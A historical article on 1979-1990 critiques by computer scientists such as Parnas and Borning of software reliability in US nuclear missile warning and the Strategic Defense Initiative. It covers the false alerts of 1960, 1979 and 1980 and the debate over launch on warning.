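# Computer scientists' critiques of software in nuclear warning and the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1979–1990

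## Missile warning, missile defense and three ways to gain confidence in software

Between 1979 and 1990, some computer scientists in the United States and Canada argued that there was no good reason to trust the software in two kinds of nuclear system. One was the American network of sensors and computers that warns of missile attacks, because a president might retaliate based on its warnings. The other was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research program on defense against nuclear missiles that President Ronald Reagan set in motion in 1983 and that newspapers nicknamed "Star Wars". Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued against the missile defense after resigning from a Pentagon advisory panel. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, argued chiefly against relying on the warning network. Their opponents, including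 other computer scientists who advised the Pentagon, replied that a sensible design would make the software feasible to build.

Both sides assumed that programs of this size would contain errors. They disagreed about how anyone could know, before a war, that the remaining errors would not make the system fail during an attack.

### Detecting a missile attack

A missile fired from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the warning system had to work within that time. Infrared sensors on satellites picked up the heat of a rocket engine within seconds of launch. Computers then took a few minutes to turn the signals into something an officer could read. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect the missiles within 15 minutes of launch. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast left less time. According to Borning, the Pershing II missiles that the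 United States stationed in Western Europe would have hit Soviet targets within 12 minutes of launch.

The reports went to NORAD, the US-Canadian command that receives and judges warnings of missile attack. Its command post was 1,200 feet under the granite of Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD passed the reports to the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Officers at these posts evaluated warnings through a series of formal conferences. A Missile Display Conference was fairly routine. A Threat Assessment Conference was more serious and brought in the senior officers on duty. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one when Borning wrote.

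NORAD's procedures also required confirmation from an independent system of a different kind, a requirement the military calls "dual phenomenology." A satellite senses the heat of an engine and a radar receives echoes from an object in flight, so whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other in the same few minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor falsely reported a mass attack during one hour in 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would do so in the same hour once in 100 million hours, or about once in 11,000 years.

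That multiplication is valid only if no single flaw can upset both. Engineers call such a flaw a common fault. Borning's example was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant in Alabama, which started in one tray of electrical cables and disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Warning data from different sensors likewise passed through shared computers and communication lines, where the false alerts of June 1980 began. Waiting for the radars to confirm an attack also takes time, leaving about 15 minutes to judge the report, reach the president, decide, and send out orders.

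Launch on warning means firing missiles in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate only after positive proof that it has taken place. (Some writers use "launch under attack" for launch on warning, others for a policy that demands stronger confirmation.) Launching early became attractive as missiles grew accurate enough to threaten even hardened underground silos, because if a country fired in time, the attacking warheads would hit empty silos. But under launch on warning, a false report that officers fail to catch leads to a real launch, whereas a country that rides out attacks would not fire because no warhead would arrive.

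### What the Strategic Defense Initiative asked of its software

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to find the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research. Part of the dispute was how literally to take the president. Parnas took the speech literally, so he required extremely high confidence that the software would work when needed. The Eastport Study Group, the SDIO panel that Parnas had left, did not expect early versions of the defense to be nearly perfect. In its report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the panel valued them for intercepting enough warheads to make a Soviet planner unsure of success. These are very different engineering targets, and for most of the decade nobody settled on one.

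In the boost phase, which lasts several minutes, a missile is large, fragile and very hot, and a hit destroys everything aboard. When the engines burn out, the missile releases a carrier called a bus, which sends perhaps ten warheads, along with any decoys, on slightly different paths. The warheads and decoys then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the main difficulty in this midcourse phase is telling them apart. In the terminal phase, which can last as little as 40 seconds, the air slows the light decoys and exposes the warheads, and the defense has a last chance to hit them with fast ground-based rockets.

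The planners wanted at least one tier of defense for each phase. The appeal, again, is that the fractions getting through multiply. If each of three tiers destroyed 90 percent of the warheads that reached it, one warhead in 1,000 would get through. But the tiers would depend on one another. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, warned in its study *SDI* (1988) that poor performance early in the battle would let many more warheads through to the later tiers and might overload them.

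Weapons able to hit a missile in its boost phase would have to be in orbit, where each station would usually be out of range of the launch sites. The Eastport Study Group assumed a weapon range of about 2,000 kilometers, so each station covered about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. Even if the Soviet launch sites were spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometers, only about a tenth of the stations could attack missiles in their boost phase, and the stations in range would change from minute to minute.

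Keeping account of all this was the job of the battle management software, the programs that track targets, assign weapons to them and coordinate the parts of the defense. The Office of Technology Assessment worked through an imaginary battle to show the steps:

- Satellites detect the exhaust plumes, and software opens a file on each moving object, separating missiles from clouds and background.
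- Computers compare what two satellites have observed and give the same object the same number.
- If three or more missiles have risen within a minute, the software orders interceptors into flight when a fourth appears.
- It pairs a numbered interceptor with a numbered target, checks the interceptor, launches it and corrects its course on the way.
- It strikes destroyed targets off the list and passes the survivors to the next tier.

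An interceptor flying at 8 kilometers per second needs 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometers, and its target warhead moves 1,750 kilometers in that time. The software must therefore aim at where the warhead will be, which requires good tracking. Adams's 1990 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, estimated that the system would have to handle thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, all within about 30 minutes. The designs of the time left people only four decisions: to put the system on alert, to release the weapons, to switch to a back-up method of calculation, and to choose among prepared tactics for the terminal phase.

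Estimates of the size of this software varied widely. The Fletcher Report, the Pentagon's first feasibility study of SDI, gave 6 to 10 million instructions. *Star Wars* (1986), in the magazine *Partisan Review*, reported estimates of 10 to 30 million lines, and Adams cited analysts who estimated more than 40 million. In July 1985 the journal *Science* quoted the computer scientist Anthony Ralston, who saw no prospect of anyone writing "10 million or 100 million" correct lines. For comparison, the combat software of the Navy's Aegis ships had about 2 million instructions.

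These figures are very uncertain. There was no design from which to count lines of code, and some people counted lines as a programmer writes them while others counted machine instructions, of which one line can produce many. The Office of Technology Assessment found that estimates at the time ranged from 2 to 30 times the size of the largest existing systems. Barry Boehm, who had devised the most popular method of estimating software costs, told the office that the estimates he knew could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Size is also only a rough guide to difficulty, since a short program can be more complex than a long one. There was less dispute about the difficulty. The Fletcher Report's fifth volume, which dealt with battle management and computing, concluded that the task would far exceed any that civil or military programmers had yet accomplished.

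### Specification, testing and proof in a pocket calculator

A pocket calculator can illustrate the terms used in the dispute. One part of it adds two positive whole numbers of up to eight digits. The specification for that part states precisely what it must do: show the sum, or show the letter E if the sum has more than eight digits. The program is a separate list of instructions that the calculator carries out, adding column by column from the right as children do at school.

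Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Trying every input is impossible in practice, even for a simple device. The computer scientist John Shore calculated that fully testing addition on an eight-digit calculator would take about 1.3 billion years at one trial per second, a calculation the Office of Technology Assessment repeated.

Program verification replaces the trials with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification for every input. For the calculator, a few lines of algebra cover every pair of numbers. In each column the program adds the digits *a* and *b* to the carry *c* from the column on the right, writes down a digit *d* and passes on a new carry *c′*, so that *a + b + c = d + 10c′*. When each column's equation is multiplied by its place value (1, 10, 100 and so on) and all eight are added, every carry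 between two columns appears once on each side and cancels. The carry into the first column is zero, so the sum of the two numbers equals the number formed by the digits *d* plus 100,000,000 times the carry out of the last column. If that last carry is 0, the display shows the true sum. If it is 1, the sum has nine digits and E is the right answer.

A proof of this kind, however, shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification had required only the last eight digits of the sum, a program that answered 99,999,999 + 1 with 0 would have met it, and the proof would have been valid even though a shopkeeper could not have relied on the calculator.

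Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require over a stated period or number of uses. It depends on the use as well as the program. For example, a calculator that fails only on a few enormous numbers may never give a shopkeeper a wrong answer. Software also fails differently from hardware. A lamp burns out unpredictably, and replacing it with another of the same make solves the problem. A program error is present from the first day and produces the same failure whenever the same inputs meet the same internal state. A spare copy of the program contains the same error, so it fails too.

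### Three ways to gain confidence

People can come to trust software they depend on through long experience using it, realistic testing, or proof. The disputes of the 1980s were about which of these was missing in each case and whether anything could replace it.

Most people come to trust most software through long experience with it. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that callers trusted the long-distance telephone network because calls had nearly always gone through before. People can safely gain such experience when failures do little harm, since a caller who loses a connection dials again and the engineers learn something. Experience also justifies confidence only under conditions like those in which people gained it. The missile warning system ran every day, so it built up a long peacetime record. But as far as anyone outside the two governments knew, it had no record of operating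 while American and Soviet forces were both on high alert, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

Realistic testing means running a system under the conditions in which it will have to work, whereas simulation imitates those conditions. Navy pilots flew the A-7 attack aircraft through planned maneuvers to test its software, at a cost of about $300,000. For Safeguard, an American missile defense of the 1970s, engineers installed a test version on the Kwajalein missile range in the Pacific and fired one or two missiles at it at a time, far fewer than a Soviet attack would have involved. Simulations can cover far more cases than realistic tests, but Borning pointed out that designers test for the circumstances they have thought of, while the worst trouble comes from those they have not. No one expected to test SDI as a whole. Its defenders on the Eastport Study Group wrote that a full-scale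 test could happen only in a war, and they looked for a design in which testing the parts would be enough.

Proving a program correct requires neither a war nor years of use, so it appealed to people who could not rely on either. In 1987 the technique was far from ready. Researchers had proved simple compilers correct (a compiler translates a program into machine instructions), but Borning judged that doing the same for programs that analyze satellite data in real time was well beyond the state of the art. Better tools might eventually close that gap, but a proof would still need a specification. For a missile defense, the specification would have to describe Soviet missiles, decoys and tactics, and Parnas stressed that nobody on the American side could know these with certainty before the battle.

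## The false missile alerts of 1960, 1979 and 1980

Three false alerts from the warning system became the critics' standard examples. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and NORAD received a report of Soviet missiles because nobody had specified how the system should handle the moon. In November 1979 an operating error put a simulated attack on the live screens. In June 1980 a chip failed in a computer whose messages carried no routine check for errors. Officers caught the mistake each time. People still disagree about how close the alerts came to causing a war, and the accounts conflict on some basic facts.

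### The moonrise of October 1960

The Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that Thule, in Greenland, was the first site planned for the early-warning radars. Computers at the site worked out whether each object on the radar could threaten North America. NORAD then saw the result on a map as an ellipse around the probable impact area, according to *BMEWS*, a description of the station's equipment.

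A radar measures distance by timing echoes. An object 3,000 miles away returns a pulse in about three hundredths of a second. On October 5, 1960, Thule's pulses traveled past Russia and struck the moon, 240,000 miles away, and the echoes took 2.6 seconds to return, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. A radar that has sent other pulses in the meantime can match a late echo to the wrong pulse and place a distant object much too near. Borning classed the alert as a failure of specification, since nobody had considered the moon when deciding how the system should act. A proof that the program met its specification would not have helped, which is why the moonrise later became a common example in arguments about such proofs.

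The sources agree that the moon caused the 1960 alert but differ on most other details. Borning wrote that the system reported a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent", and Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gave the same figure. Time, describing a television re-creation, reported more than a hundred objects on the screens, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reported dozens. Time's profile of the radar's engineer described a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on the runways. But the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), citing a once-secret 1975 history of the warning systems, says people quickly realized the report was false.

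There are also two stories about how the officers realized the warning was false. In the television version, NORAD's commander noticed that the computers showed no launch points and predicted no impact points. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, the officer in charge asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. Both may be true. It is well attested that the radar detected the moon, that NORAD received a missile warning as a result, and that officers there rejected it. The 99.9 percent figure is much less certain, since the accounts that give it date from 1987 and 2015. If a computer did produce that figure, it could only have compared the explanations its designers had allowed for, which did not include the moon.

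### The simulated attack of November 1979

By 1979 NORAD was moving to a new set of computers called the 427M system. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the system in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, about the top of the range that the Fletcher Report later estimated for SDI. It was five years behind schedule. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use standard military computers that were poorly suited to handling data as it arrived. The Air Force nevertheless accepted the system in September 1979, as GAO officials later told Congress.

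NORAD was still developing software for these computers while using them for live operations. Its officers had asked for a separate test system, but according to the National Security Archive, their superiors refused for lack of funds.

On November 9 a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's missile warning display, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts. The fullest early account is a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. Odom (1979), military assistant to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it to him in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Their display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had not detected any launches.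 Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within 60 seconds. A Threat Assessment Conference, the second of the three levels of alarm, judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

By then ten fighters had taken off from bases in the United States and Canada. So had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on a higher alert, but some later accounts contradict him. Gulf News, citing *The New York Times*, reported that missile bases went on a "low level alert", and Kimball (2019) says that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks and could question the commanders, so his version deserves more weight, although he was defending the system and ended with a list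 of reassuring points for Congress and the press. The figure of six minutes is less certain. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway".

The most popular explanation for the 1979 alert is that somebody loaded the wrong tape. UPI (2019) reported that a lieutenant colonel put a war games tape into the wrong machine. Borning wrote that a test tape was loaded into a computer that was connected to the live system through human error. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. It says NORAD was deliberately running the attack scenario as a software test, and the data then crossed "inexplicably" into the regular display.

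NORAD's investigators never determined how the test data reached the live system. They spent four months trying and ran their last test in February 1980. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force that they could not replicate the exact failure, and left open "human error, computer error, or a combination of both". It is well attested that test data reached the live system and that NORAD was testing where this could happen, but the story of the lieutenant colonel and the wrong machine is not. It is still fair to call this an error of operation, as GAO did, because NORAD chose to run tests on the live system, however the data got across. The remedy was the separate test facility that NORAD had originally wanted, which cost $16 million.

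### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by sending messages over them continuously. These messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. A small computer called a communications multiplexer put them together. In late May and early June 1980 a chip in this computer began to fail, and it replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. (Borning wrote of random digits, but the official reports specify 2s in random places.)

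Communications engineers had standard ways to catch such errors. In the simplest, the sender adds up the digits of a message and sends the total with it, and the receiver adds them up again. If 000 is sent with a total of 0 but arrives as 200, the totals differ and the receiver rejects the message. This works as long as the sender computes the total before the fault occurs. NORAD's messages had no such protection, which Borning called "a grave oversight".

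The first sign of trouble came on May 28, when 2,020 missiles appeared on a Strategic Air Command display for six seconds. The only response was to start a technical investigation. The main alert came on June 3, and two official accounts describe it in detail. *False Missile Alert* (1980) is a Department of Defense memorandum from Brown to Carter, and *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) is a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater.

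- At 1:26 a.m. in Omaha (2:26 a.m. in Washington), the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count quickly reached 200.
- Officers there called NORAD, which had no indication of any launch. In less than two minutes the duty controller sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- The display cleared. The crews shut down their engines but stayed in the aircraft.
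- Six minutes after the first false display, 2,020 land-based missiles appeared.
- At 12 minutes the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer called a Missile Display Conference. Shortly afterward it showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly hit their targets already.
- The duty officer raised the meeting to a Threat Assessment Conference, and NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no attack.
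- The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the Strategic Air Command ended its alert one minute later.

Borning gave a much shorter duration, 3 minutes and 12 seconds, which other writers have repeated. Hart and Goldwater, his main source, do not give that figure, and Brown's account, written four days after the event, rules it out for the alert as a whole. Borning also wrote that the officers in the Threat Assessment Conference talked for three minutes, so his figure may be the length of that conference.

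The crews of about 100 B-52 bombers started their engines. Missile crews went on higher alert, and submarines also received word. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the national airborne command post taxied into position for takeoff before the Pentagon's watch officer told it to hold. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer had called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically started takeoff preparations for the Pacific aircraft, which left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

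The duty officers had three reasons to doubt the warning. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers of missiles did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's screens got their data by another route and never showed the false missiles. This helped its officers reject the warning, but it also kept them from seeing the false data their computers were sending to everyone else.

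A famous story from a memoir by the former CIA director Robert Gates may belong to this night. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive placed the calls in November 1979. Kimball and the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* place them on June 3, 1980. The later date seems more likely because that alert began at about the right hour in Washington and 2,200 is the kind of number the failing chip produced, although 250 is not. According to the National Security Archive, Odom also listened to the Pentagon's conference call during the June alert and described it as "eerie".

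After June 3, NORAD's engineers added a program to catch the error if it happened again, and ran the computers in the same configuration to see whether it would. The error recurred at 3:38 p.m. on June 6, and the new program failed to stop it. Bomber crews started their engines again. This time the officers did not escalate to a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

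Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, though this diagnosis was slightly uncertain. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests. The repairs did not depend on whether the chip was to blame. NORAD gave the line-test messages a format that nobody could mistake for an attack report, and added the missing error checks. A new display showed its officers what they were sending to other command posts. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. Technicians also inspected more than 3,000 wires and found errors to correct.

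### How near the alerts came to war

Hart and Goldwater rejected the suggestion that the June alerts had brought the country close to nuclear war. In their view "the total system worked properly", because people recognized that the information from the electronics was false. Crews started the bombers' engines as a precaution against losing the aircraft on the ground, and an attack would have required many more steps, all under senior civilian and military control. Brown had drawn much the same conclusion about the November 1979 alert. Borning, a critic of the system, agreed that the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles. More recently, a commentator in Warrior Maven cited the Senate report to argue that claims of a near miss were "greatly exaggerated".

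The officers had frequent practice. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about seven a day, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four Threat Assessment Conferences met in that time. Two concerned the false attacks, one a Soviet training launch, and one a falling rocket body that a radar in Oregon registered as a submarine-launched missile. Odom received a call about the rocket body at four in the morning and told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

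Brown was more worried than his public position suggested. He told Carter in the Department of Defense memorandum that the June failures had weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. GAO auditors thought the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

The other reading is that people caught the errors because they had time and no particular reason to expect an attack. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that officers might have been quicker to launch bombers, or do worse, if the false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tensions. A test was unlikely to coincide with a false alert. The Future of Life Institute puts Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year in the early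 1980s, so if they came at random times, the chance of one during a particular hour was about 1 in 160. A crisis is more worrying, because it would affect everyone's judgment at once and could last for weeks.

There was no acute military crisis during the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes tension in November 1979 as low, but US–Soviet relations had already worsened, and by June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. An earlier false alarm did happen during a crisis. In *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in *The Washington Star*, Fryklund (1962) reported that signals at the Strategic Air Command suggested an attack at the height of the Berlin crisis in late 1961. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs rushed to runways around the world, but they did not take off, and the alarm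 was over in four minutes. Tension therefore does not always prevent good judgment, though this is only one case.

The Soviet reaction is harder to assess. After the 1979 alert, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". If Soviet officers had seen American bombers start their engines, they might have raised their own alert level, which might then have appeared on American sensors as further evidence of an attack. According to Borning, Pentagon officials said they had seen no discernible rise in Soviet readiness on June 3, but they would not rule out another false alert starting such a chain of reactions.

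The first reading seems right about these particular days, but it does not justify much confidence about a crisis. A handful of correct judgments is too few, because even if officers would misjudge one serious false alert in ten, they would still be more likely than not to get five in a row right. The checks that exposed the errors also varied. In June 1980 the false numbers were absurd and differed from screen to screen. In November 1979 the data came from a scenario designed to resemble an attack, so it mattered much more that the sensors had detected nothing. In 1960 the false report came from the sensor itself, and there were no warning satellites yet to check it against.

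The repairs also could not cover faults that nobody had found yet. In 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD had addressed the causes of its earlier false reports, but that "the false events have not stopped". Further false alerts would be tolerable as long as officers had time to investigate them, but a policy of launch on warning would leave very little time. On June 3, 1980, the officers doubted the warning within minutes, but they took 32 minutes to close the conference, slightly longer than a Soviet missile needed to reach the United States.

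## Launch on warning: Alan Borning's argument and Clifford Johnson's lawsuit

Declassified records show that American officials had argued since the late 1950s about whether to fire missiles before an attack landed, and that they repeatedly raised the danger of a false warning (National Security Archive, 2019). In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, briefed President Dwight Eisenhower on infrared sensors that might give enough warning to launch in time. Around 1960, National Security Council staff pointed out that a president can recall bombers but not missiles, and they doubted that the country should fire missiles solely because a warning system reported an attack. According to a witness, Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so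 that enough would survive.

The warning satellites of the early 1970s made launch on warning practical. Harold Brown thought it would make an attack on the American missile fields look risky to Soviet planners, and as Carter's defense secretary he supported adding a "launch under attack" option to the nuclear war plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically. In the fall of 1979 William Odom, the White House aide who later took the calls about the false alerts, asked that the option be cancelled. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough", that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. The option stayed in the plan, and President Reagan later signed a directive under which the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but would leave Soviet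 planners unsure whether it might do so.

The research institute RAND estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president decided to launch. If Soviet missiles took 30 minutes to arrive and radars confirmed them after 15, a president who waited for that confirmation would have about eight minutes to decide. One critic in the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide that quickly, but thought no policy should require it.

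Some opponents had run weapons programs. Schaefer (1981) recounted in *'Launch On Warning'* that Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought launch on warning technically possible but objected to a "preprogrammed President". William Perry, who had headed Pentagon research, said that launch on warning "amounts to turning over the decision to start World War III". Others used the same fear to argue for more weapons. They wanted the Air Force to move its planned MX missiles among many shelters, so that the missiles could survive an attack and nobody would need to fire them early.

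In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed putting the MX in existing silos instead. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told senators that the missiles would be vulnerable there "only if we ride out the attack". They refused to say whether the country was moving toward launch under attack.

### Borning's argument

Borning's 1987 article has four premises:

1. Missiles are becoming accurate enough to destroy silos and command posts, so both governments feel pressure to fire their own missiles before they lose them.
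2. A country that launches on warning needs an almost faultless warning system, because an error could start a nuclear war.
3. People can be confident in such a complex system only after it has worked for a considerable time under the conditions in which they will rely on it.
4. Those conditions include a crisis with both countries' forces on high alert, and nobody can responsibly create crises for practice.

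Borning concluded that neither government could responsibly adopt a policy that assumes its warning computers will not fail.

The figures on accuracy support the first premise. The older Titan II missile had a reported accuracy of 1,300 meters, and the Minuteman III 280 meters. But Borning did not think governments had to give in to the pressure. He thought it came from the belief that a nuclear force needed weapons at fixed, known sites. Accurate missiles did not threaten submarines at sea, so a country could rely on its submarines and wait. This was harder for the Soviet Union, which kept more of its warheads on land.

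A government might reduce the risk by using launch on warning only during crises, as Borning thought it almost certainly would. This removes the risk in quiet years, but the government would then be turning on a system it distrusts when it most needs caution and when its officers are most likely to believe a false report.

The premise about experience is the easiest to dispute, since people do rely on some systems that they cannot fully test. Neumann (1985) published an example in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an online discussion list. It came from Martin Moore, an RCA analyst who had written most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys stray missiles before they reach populated areas. Engineers could not fully test the system without deliberately blowing up a missile, yet Moore judged the risk of failure acceptably low. His example is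 a fair reply to the claim that untested software must fail, but the warning system is much harder to test realistically, because that would require a nuclear crisis.

Borning also gave examples of rare faults that careful engineers had missed. The first space shuttle had four main computers running the same program, plus a backup. Programmers' correction of a timing error had created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start up out of step with one another, and this fault delayed the first launch at the last minute. At those odds, engineers could start the computers 30 times and still have a 64 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, ran for several years before one unusual hardware malfunction brought down the whole network in October 1980, although its designers had specifically tried to prevent that.

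Experience with a warning system goes out of date. Borning cited an estimate that 20 to 50 percent of corrections to programs introduce a new error. Each new type of weapon also changes what the warning system has to do, so a long record with last year's system is weaker evidence of how this year's will perform.

### Two forces that react to each other

Borning treated the American and Soviet warning systems, and the forces they served, as one system. The warning systems were not wired together, but an alert on one side could set off a chain of alerts on both, as people had feared in June 1980. He compared this to the mobilizations of 1914, when each European power's preparations for war prompted the others to prepare too.

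Whether such a chain dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side responds to a rise in the other's alert level with a rise half as large. An initial rise of one step then leads to rises of a half, a quarter and so on. The total, including the first step, is no more than two steps, so the chain dies out. If each response is as large as the rise that caused it, the chain continues until both forces reach their highest alert level. In calm times officers hesitate and look for innocent explanations, which keeps the responses small. In a crisis they have reasons to respond more strongly, and Borning described the two forces as becoming "more tightly coupled".

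A crisis also makes unrelated errors look connected. Borning took an example from the political scientist Paul Bracken. On the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then meant one massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans. The fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

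The coupling made testing harder. NORAD's engineers could improve their own computers, but they could not run tests with the Soviet half of the system or examine its software. Borning could not find out whether Soviet computers had produced false alerts like the American ones.

Borning tried to show only that there was considerable doubt about whether engineers could make complex military systems reliable enough, not that the systems would fail. He thought the greatest danger was a combination of problems, such as a crisis, alerts that reinforced one another, a design flaw and a human mistake. He considered an isolated computer or operator error probably not a main risk of nuclear war at the time. The errors of 1979 and 1980 ended well, but this does not refute him, because they came one at a time and when there was no acute military crisis.

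### Garwin's fifty missiles

Richard Garwin, a physicist and defense consultant, admitted that a system for launching under attack might err but thought the risk worth taking. According to Schaefer, Garwin considered launch on warning morally superior because the missiles would not be aimed at Soviet silos and so would be no use for a surprise attack. His plan was also more cautious than the phrase "launch on warning" suggests. The government would enable the system only if its submarines became vulnerable. Several infrared satellites would watch for an attack. National leaders would decide only whether a massive attack was under way, because every later step would be settled in advance. About 50 Minuteman III missiles would then launch unarmed, and their warheads would arm only if they received a coded command in flight, which nobody would send if the warning proved false.

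Garwin calculated the chance that lightning or electrical noise would randomly reproduce the launch code. He assumed a 20-digit code and, to be generous to the critics, 1,000 random signals a minute, although he expected fewer than one a year.

- A random signal has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching a 20-digit code.
- At 1,000 signals a minute, about 526 million arrive in a year.
- The chance of an accidental match is therefore about 5 in a trillion per year, or one match in 190 billion years.

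Garwin expressed the result as a loss of less than 0.1 seconds from the average human life, which is about right. Someone with 35 years left to live would have roughly a 1 in 5 billion chance of being alive when the accident happened, and would lose about half of those years if it did. Averaged over everyone, that comes to a tenth of a second. Garwin's actual design required two codes, which would make an accidental launch far less likely.

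The calculation covers random noise that passes for a launch order, but not a real order that the president gives because of a false warning. If, for illustration, the leadership would accept a false report of a mass attack once in 10,000 years, that would be about 19 million times as often as the accident in Garwin's calculation, and the length of the code would hardly affect the total risk. Borning therefore called the calculation correct in a narrow sense but "most misleading".

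Borning also objected that Garwin would have launched on infrared data alone, without waiting for radar. Additional satellites protect against one breaking down, but a heat source on the ground could mislead all of them. In 1975 a large gas pipeline fire dazzled an American warning satellite over Siberia, and according to Schaefer, the military readily assumed that the Soviet Union had used a secret weapon against it.

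Garwin's plan to launch the missiles unarmed is a better answer to false alarms. It would give American officers much of the flight time to discover a mistake, and during the false alarm of June 1980 they had serious doubts within minutes. But Soviet officers would see 50 missiles coming, with no way to know that the warheads were unarmed, and would have at most 30 minutes to decide whether to launch their own. Much of the danger of an American false alarm would then depend on the judgment of Soviet officers, which is the kind of interaction that worried Borning.

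### Official policy and actual practice

People who argued about whether to adopt launch on warning assumed that the United States had not already done so. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command told Congress that it was an option "we have and must maintain", because Soviet planners would always have to allow for it. He described it as a possibility held in reserve, as did Reagan's directive.

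Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer and later a Defense Department official, disagreed. He testified that official statements were a poor guide to what the forces would do. The United States was "operationally geared for launch on warning", he said, because it had little confidence that it could absorb an attack and then retaliate. He called the warning system fairly fault-tolerant, but not enough to justify relying on it so heavily. His view deserves weight because he had rehearsed launch on warning himself, about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974 by his later account.

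Blair's testimony also points to the strongest objection to Borning's argument. Riding out an attack depends on command posts and communication lines that would have to work after nuclear explosions, and nobody could test those realistically either, as Borning himself said at length. If lack of testing is a reason to distrust launch on warning, then it is a reason to distrust riding out an attack too.

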